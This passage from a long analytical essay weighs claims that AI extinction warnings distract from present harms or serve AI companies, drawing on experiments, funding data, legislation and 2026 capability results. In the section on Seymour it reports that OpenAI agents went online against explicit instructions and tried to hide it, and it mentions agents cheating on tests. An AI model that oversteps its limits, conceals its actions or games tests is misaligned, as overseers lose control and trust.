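His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, because cold weather had stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the actual rate was nearer one in 100. For a failure that might kill eight billion people, Price wanted a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident in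 ten million flights. Someone who wants the subject dropped would therefore have to be almost certain that the danger isn't real. Price doubted that a journal's editors could have gathered the expertise to be that certain, especially when leading AI researchers disagreed with them.

One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, a person could block any activity by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Price is right about the estimates, but they are personal judgements and won't persuade a critic who thinks they are worthless.

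The reply works against anyone who wants no discussion of extinction at all, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes no attention away from present harms. A ship's crew should watch for icebergs, but they may miss a fire below deck while watching. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and wants the same institutions to deal with both kinds of risk. His rule also helps Marcetic, because it implies that people should take seriously a false intelligence report that could start a war between two nuclear powers, even if it probably wouldn't have gone that far.

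### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

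Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

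The table shows how the answers of people who read extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. Each measure appears twice because Hoes and Gilardi repeated it in June.

| What people rated | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
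| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first experiment they also made people more willing to believe that it could cause present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Most of the other differences could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than extinction.

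The fall of 0.42 is harder to dismiss. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which made it more likely that chance would produce an impressive result, so they adjusted their P values, which measure how easily chance could have produced each result. The adjusted value for this fall was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Without the adjustment, it would have been well below the cut-off. A critic should also expect such a fall, because a biased hiring program may seem less important next to the end of humanity, even to someone who thinks such bias is quite likely.

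The June experiment did not repeat the result. It had more participants, and each of them rated every statement on the list instead of one chosen at random, so it should have been more precise. Judging from the published figures, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. That range includes a small distraction, but not one as large as in May. Half of the May participants were British, though, and all of the June participants were American, so British readers might still react differently. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text than in their title, writing that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

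Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments don't show what years of such headlines do. Most of the questions also let people rate everything highly, whereas a newspaper editor has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

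The experiments also leave out questions that matter to socialists. Hoes and Gilardi included job losses among the present harms, and they measured nineteen outcomes, including support for AI regulation, willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI and the importance of other social issues. But none of the outcomes was about taxing wealth, joining a union or who should own AI companies. The experiments are good evidence that extinction headlines don't make people forget about biased software, but they provide very little evidence about whether the headlines make people less interested in changing the economy.

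Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of extinction warnings, said when the article appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, mainly because of what he saw in politics. He thought campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

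### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to write out the distraction argument in full so they could test each part. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Their first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies keep public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Their second premise is that if talk of extinction does all this, it distracts from present harms.

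Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it would have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They are probably right about 2023, but they go too far in claiming that there is no evidence of a causal link. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Even so, investing in OpenAI doesn't take money away from campaigns against biased software.

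Executives are prominent in AI policy, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually got their way by playing down risks. They concede that executives who argue for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but they doubt that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence, which came with their money.

On the third effect, they give two examples of companies behaving in other ways. Google switched off its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called unacceptable. A few months later, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive contracts to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted to draw everyone's attention to future dangers would have little reason to silence the people describing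 them. Two examples can't establish how companies usually behave, but they count against the idea of a deliberate strategy.

For the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues looked mainly at California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Later events have weakened this example. In September 2025 Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. These results don't show that concern about extinction displaced concern about labour. The legislature had passed both bills, as well as one to protect children who use companion chatbots, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto. Business groups had opposed the union bill, and Newsom objected that its rules were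 too broad.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because one problem can gain attention without another losing it. They admit that trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data helps people now, but on some views of the extinction risk it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which is fair for the version they wrote. But their version leaves out the most direct ways one cause can hurt another. Even without hype or scheming executives, a foundation can move a grant, a graduate student can pick a different subject, and a government can assign an office a different task.

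In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, looked for signs that warnings of extinction had distracted from present harms. He found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady since the warnings of that spring, and that foundations were still funding work on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. The British AI summit was a partial exception because it concentrated on extreme risks. That may not show distraction, since international climate meetings also tend to leave local air pollution to national governments. This evidence was useful at the time, but it covered only a few months, and foundations and governments often take years to change direction.

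### Newspapers and research papers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles about AI that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to find and sort the harms in them. About 12,400 articles described at least one harm. In the United States, 37.3 percent of these articles covered economic, social or environmental harms such as rising inequality, and 31.1 percent covered deliberate misuse. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2 percent, and the safety and failures of AI systems in 20.0 percent.

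Extinction must have made up less than 20 percent, because the last category also includes ordinary faults, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily get around. Within that category, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-wing outlets about unreliable products. So the Americans who read most about extinction were probably not the ones socialists hoped to recruit.

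Allaham and colleagues could use only articles that were free to read, and they did not report how coverage changed from year to year. Their sample also ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when extinction became a much bigger story.

Research papers give a clearer picture of change over time. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of each year's papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, while their share stayed between about 5 and 7 percent. At the technical conferences, where most AI researchers publish, the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025, and the safety share overtook it.

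That fall at the technical conferences gives some support to the attention version, but the number of ethics papers grew over the same period. The two fields also don't seem to share many people. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers, more than 80 percent of collaborations stay within one field or the other. If safety were growing mainly by recruiting ethics researchers, more of them would probably have co-authors in both fields. Most papers don't discuss the other field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that when they do, ethics researchers are more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other side's way of seeing the problem.

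Silva's classification also shows that "safety" in these papers seldom means extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about deceptive models, dangerous abilities, biological weapons, or controlling AI systems that might resist. A company that sells chatbots would want much of the other research even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Safety and ethics papers together made up only 9.2 percent of all the papers over the six years. If research on present harms is short of people, it loses far more of them to ordinary work on improving AI than to AI safety.

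Silva's main complaint is about whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Several studies have found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, even though the filters are a safety measure. Silva concedes that this division partly follows from the definitions, which put most work on bias under ethics. The label can still matter in practice. Leading AI companies have policies that commit them to act when a model becomes too dangerous, but most of these policies have no trigger for racial discrimination, however severe. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. This is a gap, but the companies might have left discrimination out anyway.

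### Where the money goes

Loi and colleagues cite a figure of $336 million for Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety. That figure comes from a 2023 online estimate covering several years, and it is now far too low. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent nearly $490 million on long-term risks in 2025 alone.

Foundations that focus on present harms have less to spend on AI, but they have also been giving more. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, promised over $200 million for AI that serves the public. In October 2025, a similar group announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years in areas including democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving spends on long-term risks. The comparison is rough, because Coefficient Giving's total includes work on pandemics and Humanity AI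 isn't the only source of money for AI ethics.

Smaller grants show a similar pattern. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased facial recognition, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, just after the first wave of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year.

The gap between $490 million and $100 million is large, but it doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who chose their causes with the methods of effective altruism. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent more on malaria or farm animals, and it is hard to imagine them paying for a campaign against capitalism. AI safety may well have drawn money away from people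 who are suffering now, but more likely from children who need bed nets than from workers managed by algorithms.

Labour organizations depend even less on these donors, because unions get most of their money from members' dues. American unions have about 14 million members, and if each paid only $500 a year, dues would total $7 billion, fourteen times what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks in 2025. Unions spend most of their dues on bargaining and administration, so a union that wants to hire AI experts may still need a foundation's help. But American unions have been weak for decades, and philanthropists who worry about superintelligence did not contribute to that weakness.

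### A change of name in London

Of all governments, Britain's is the most likely to have neglected present harms out of concern about extinction. It launched its AI Safety Institute at the November 2023 summit whose agenda Nick Clegg had criticised. But the institute's early plans covered harms to society, including bias, as well as the loss of human control.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also continued to work on controlling advanced AI. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping future systems to their intended goals. Loi and colleagues cite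 this fund as a sign of misplaced priorities.

So the institute dropped bias but kept alignment, much as the attention version predicts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that an influential agenda can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms, and an institute that stops looking for bias will find less of it. But some of the harms the institute took up instead, such as fraud and child abuse, are also happening now.

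Fear of extinction is also an unlikely reason for the change. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI. British ministers wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, where "safety" and "bias" had both become suspect words. On his first day back in office, President Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, ending both its protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for the most powerful models. In June 2025 his administration removed "safety" from the name of the American institute too.

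## Do extinction warnings exaggerate AI and serve the companies that build it?

Even if warnings of extinction take nothing away from campaigns against present harms, they might still help AI companies make money. Critics who call the warnings a distraction that serves these companies usually claim both that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and that they help the companies make money. Each claim needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other. A locksmith who warns of burglars may be right about the burglars and still sell more locks, and a company can lose customers by exaggerating the danger of its product.

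### Criti-hype and the stochastic parrot

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 with outside critics in mind. He complained that they accepted start-ups' claims that their products would transform the world, and only said the change would be bad instead of good. Critics of social media, for example, credited Facebook with the power over people's minds that its sales staff promised to advertisers. A Vice podcast that applied the idea to AI introduced him by remarking that people who predict ruin from a technology are usually selling something.

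Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin applies the term to company insiders. This is a more serious charge, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them, while a professor who repeats an advertisement earns nothing from it.

Critics who call a warning hype need some idea of what the technology can do, and much of the left got its idea from the linguist Emily Bender. In 2020 she and her colleague Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the castaway, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no experience of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form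 of language cannot learn its meaning.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its famous name. A stochastic (random) parrot strings words together according to how they have combined in the past, without reference to what they mean. Much of the paper was about other problems, and it recommended that developers first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost of large models, and that they choose and document their training data instead of taking in everything on the web. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper's publication, so playing down a company's product can also put someone's job at risk.

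In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna add an economic argument. If AI can't think, the money and attention it gets need another explanation, and theirs is that AI is a con "to line someone's pockets". Talk of extinction then looks like part of the con, because warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful.

They may be right that language models understand nothing, but a machine can do a task well without understanding it. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without knowing what a king is. Today's chatbots will give advice on fending off a bear with sticks, whether or not they know what a bear is. The octopus is also an outdated picture of how models learn, because developers now train them on images as well as text and reward them for working code and correct answers.

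### What much of the left took as settled

Kagan-Kans found the parrot argument, often reduced to "autocomplete", in *The Nation*, the *New Republic*, the *New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. The *New York Review* described chatbots as plagiarists that rearrange fragments of people's writing. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that progress, "already slowing", would stall. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a much better model within weeks.

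He compares this to an old argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet much because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. That argument ignores how the molecule absorbs heat. Similarly, "It only predicts the next word" may describe the mechanism correctly, but we can't judge from that how large the effects will be.

Kagan-Kans also thinks the left holds contradictory views about jobs. The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow, for instance, expects bosses to fire productive workers and replace them with AI that can't do the work. This is less contradictory than Kagan-Kans suggests, because bosses sometimes make expensive mistakes. But they tend to notice when the work stops getting done, so AI that can't do the work should threaten fewer jobs, and for less time, than AI that can.

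Kagan-Kans chose his quotations to make a point, and they don't show what most people on the left believe. One reader replied that left-wing critics had engaged with AI all along, by writing about its effects on work and the environment and its unpaid use of other people's writing. Another, a historian, reported that scholars in the humanities worry less about whether AI works than about what it has done to education. Kagan-Kans grants that the technology industry deserved some disbelief after spending the previous decade on cryptocurrency. He adds that researchers who expected rapid progress have tended to leave universities for companies. People who listen mainly to academics therefore hear mostly from sceptics, while people inside the companies hear mostly from optimists.

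By September 2026 the consensus had broken. *The Nation*, which had earlier compared AI to a calculator, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

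A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and most of the tasks are software problems with answers that a computer can check. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for three days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople nevertheless pass the graph around as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

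The mathematical results of the same autumn are stronger evidence against the parrot argument. Computer scientists had long assumed that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that each extra variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. In October an OpenAI system refuted this. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes a proof that a computer had checked line by line, followed within days by simpler proofs from human researchers. Anthropic published its own refutation, and one of its models had found the core of it with no human input. A system that only rearranged what experts had written would have repeated their assumption. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

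Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward a model millions of times for being right. It found less evidence about work that is hard to check. Even in those two fields, progress is uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed a Claude model in software engineering.

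Epoch's staff then tested AI on their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes how they gave models regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The leading models averaged 65 percent in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that Anthropic's newest model had reached 82 percent, but that none of six models had met the full standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

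METR's update provides similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Neither the word "autocomplete" nor a list of AI's most famous proofs is a good guide to what AI can do. But extinction warnings are about future systems, and they depend heavily on the claim that AI will speed up AI research until humans can no longer control its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested whether this speedup had begun. Newsroom America summarizes its finding as a possible doubling of the pace. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic blacked out most of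 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. She thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is capabilities improving twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much to the research. She calculates that if the gains compound, a "naive" extrapolation, as she calls it, leads to superintelligence within a year. One reason to call it naive is that the models are weak at judging research. A sceptic can also fairly complain that the company with the most to gain from looking powerful decides which evidence the public may see.

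The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is no socialist, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The capability evidence supports something like that distinction. It gives good reason to take precautions against powerful AI, but nobody can derive Evan Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction from a time horizon or a proof.

### Which left-wing arguments survive?

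Some critics' arguments depend on AI being weak. Matt Scherer, writing for the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, argues that mass unemployment is as speculative as extinction because AI has not measurably raised productivity. National figures still give him some support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its recent range. But factories took decades to reorganize around the electric motor, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will never replace much labour. The same objection applies to Bender and Hanna's promise that AI won't take people's jobs.

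In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix (2025) advises the left not to base its case on such claims. Calling something hype is a technical judgement about whether it works. Blix sees AI as a series of political projects, and thinks hardly any of the problems would disappear if all the hype vanished overnight.

Some present harms happen because AI fails, and others happen because it works. Scientific American mentions wrongful arrests, which better face recognition might reduce, and the military errors Branko Marcetic describes are also failures. But software that watches workers closely enough to shave minutes off their pay becomes more useful to an employer as it improves, and so does a surveillance network. A critic who has spent years arguing that AI is useless will be badly prepared for harms from AI that works.

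Doctorow's account of how AI companies attract money also gets stronger if the technology works well. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Doctorow says investors are promised that a boss will fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to an AI company. Current Affairs' objection to private control of AI gets stronger too, because the companies would have more power if their claims were true.

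### The sales pitch

Doctorow's version of the pitch doesn't mention extinction, but Seymour thinks extinction is part of it. He starts by arguing that the danger doesn't make sense. During training, a developer measures the gap between a model's output and the right answer, then adjusts the model to shrink it. Researchers may call shrinking the gap the model's goal because the word helps them predict what the model will do. Seymour thinks such a goal is a regular output of the engineering and doesn't cause anything. The extinction story requires a goal that produces further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He thinks a language model can't have that kind of goal because it is a fixed function with no inner life and no existence between uses.

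The distinction is a good one, but a machine can be dangerous without an inner life. A guided missile has none, and it still corrects its course when the target moves. The danger depends on whether a system keeps pursuing a result when something gets in its way, and OpenAI's agents did. Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin that they went onto the internet against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. Developers also run models for hours at a time with notes and files to work from, so an agent can persist even though the underlying function is fixed. Seymour has a stronger case if he means that these systems lack lasting aims. Cheating on one test doesn't show that an agent has aims beyond that test, and the classic extinction scenario requires a machine that has them.

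His account of the business side doesn't require anyone to lie. He argues that the risk itself serves as the justification for raising a great deal of money, because if conscientious people don't build the dangerous machine, worse people will. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) had already called hype a structural part of an industry that runs on venture capital. Venture capitalists invest years before there are profits, so a company has to sell them a picture of the future.

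Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the warnings are convenient for the executives whether or not they believe them. Writing in the Intercept, an American investigative news site, she says the people who profit from AI are also likely to profit from investment in AI safety. She finds the timing suspicious because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

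But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic explains the timing at least as well. Lennard also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against reading them as a sales pitch. If the executives hoped to make voters forget about data centres, they failed. Two months later, candidates of both parties were campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) by the law firm WilmerHale.

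In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) is sure that AI won't exterminate anyone, but he thought the fear might help the movement against big technology companies. Acquaintances who seldom talked about AI were suddenly asking him about it.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the most elaborate case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks that executives make themselves indispensable by warning of catastrophe, justify unlimited spending by racing to build superintelligence, and keep democratic oversight away by claiming a unique responsibility. He points out that people have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. Such a date is soon enough to justify investment now but distant enough to postpone any reckoning. He grants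 that theorists of superintelligence clarified some real questions about control, but objects to how companies have used their ideas.

O'Sullivan is persuasive about how executives use the idea of extinction, but less so when he calls the effect intentional. His best example, Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, shows financial interests overriding OpenAI's board, but not anyone using fear of extinction to increase profits.

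Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make an academic version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, using the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic. In the classic case, newspapers exaggerate a small incident, officials condemn an unpopular group, experts recommend controls, and the controls remain after the panic ends. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is inverted, because the powerful people who would normally lead it are raising an alarm about their own product, and the villain is an imaginary machine. They blame the vagueness of the word "AI", which covers everything from spam filters to machines that don't exist yet. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a single force may therefore help companies market it that way.

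Luccioni and LaCroix are right about the word, but their history starts too late, because the warnings are older than the AI industry. They also report that New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction. Those halts have more to do with electricity and water than with extinction, but public hostility to "AI" clearly does the companies some harm.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the industry has told its story about AI for so long that it now believes it. That may be true of some executives. If so, their warnings can't be the deliberate trick that Paris Marx implied they were on Democracy Now! in October by saying what technology companies "want us to believe".

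### Wolves and independent witnesses

Phillips answers with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which villagers lose their sheep to a real wolf because earlier false alarms have stopped them from checking. Past warnings of doom from overpopulation, tiny self-copying robots and black holes made in a particle accelerator did not come true, but Phillips concludes that people should still look at the evidence each time. His example of the "millennium bug", a fault in how older computers stored dates, supports him better than he notices. The bug did little damage in January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years repairing it.

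The fable is an argument only against people who refuse to look, and it doesn't make the latest alarm any more likely to be true. In his Jacobin article, republished by Portside, Phillips therefore also cites people who gain nothing from hype. Dozens of researchers without a financial stake have called for stronger precautions. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to the whole banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute studies cyberattacks and catastrophic failures.

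These warnings are evidence against the idea that the industry invented the danger, but they don't all describe the same danger. Bailey is worried about banks, and a person can share his worry while dismissing extinction as nonsense. Phillips concedes this, and says that readers needn't find extinction especially plausible to accept that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow. Geoffrey Hinton's warning is better evidence that the industry didn't invent the risk of extinction, since he left Google to speak about it.

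### What the companies did about a law

Critics disagree about how the warnings would help companies in their dealings with government. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them avoid regulation. Andrew Ng thinks large companies want regulation because it would burden competitors who give their models away. If light rules and heavy rules both count as proof that the warnings serve the companies, no outcome could disprove the accusation. A fairer test is how the companies responded when a legislature considered a particular law.

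California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

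| Company or person | Earlier position on extinction | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 warning | Opposed |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed it | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed it | Asked for a weaker bill, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Elon Musk | Had warned for about a decade | Supported |
| Meta | Nick Clegg played the danger down | Opposed |
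| Andreessen Horowitz | Marc Andreessen dismissed it | Opposed |

The theory that companies spread fear to get rules that only they can afford doesn't fit well with OpenAI's opposition to a state bill that exempted small developers and would have applied mainly to the largest companies. If the theory were right, OpenAI should have welcomed the bill, especially as it threatened Meta, which gives its models away and can't shut down the copies. In May 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The state bill required no licence, but OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous".

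O'Sullivan's theory fits the evidence better, since two of the three companies whose leaders had signed the warning fought the first serious American bill to act on it, and the third got the bill weakened. But these facts also fit an even simpler explanation, that companies dislike binding rules even when their leaders are afraid of AI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, as did the actors' union. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it might create a false sense of security by ignoring smaller models.

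### Money in the midterms

By 2026 the companies were funding opposing sides in the dispute over AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that attacked candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the largest models. Meta set up its own campaign groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation.

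The industry's political spending achieved little. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence.

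The biggest spenders were trying to defeat the people who take extinction warnings seriously, which needs explaining if those warnings are a sales pitch. OpenAI is the hardest case for either side, because its chief executive joined the call for a slowdown in September while its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the politicians most likely to impose one. Anthropic's $20 million is easier to explain as self-interest, since a company that has already spent heavily on safety might want the law to make its competitors do the same.

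### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

The best evidence that extinction warnings serve AI companies is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The people who tested a company's models would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which would be very hard to prove about a kind of accident that has never happened. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

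All these provisions would have helped Anthropic whether or not its warnings were true. A company that defines the remedy for the danger it creates will probably choose one it finds acceptable.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testers inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

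Sacks's charge is plausible in one respect, because a rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader in the lead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. But the waiting period would apply only to companies with much stronger models, which would give everyone behind them time to catch up. A company that only hoped to look impressive would also have little reason to want inspectors who can stop a training run. Whether the plan amounts to capture will depend on details such as who picks the inspectors and whether a small company could afford to comply. Sacks invests in technology companies for a living, so he is not a disinterested judge of these details either.

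Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Giving up time in a race is a sacrifice for the company's stated beliefs, though it may be a small one. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to security researchers. In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch (2026) discusses the charge that this was "doom marketing" and compares it to a comedy sketch in which a mad scientist holds a telethon to raise his own ransom. Katch then begins to doubt the charge. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Keeping a model from most customers loses sales, although it is also good publicity.

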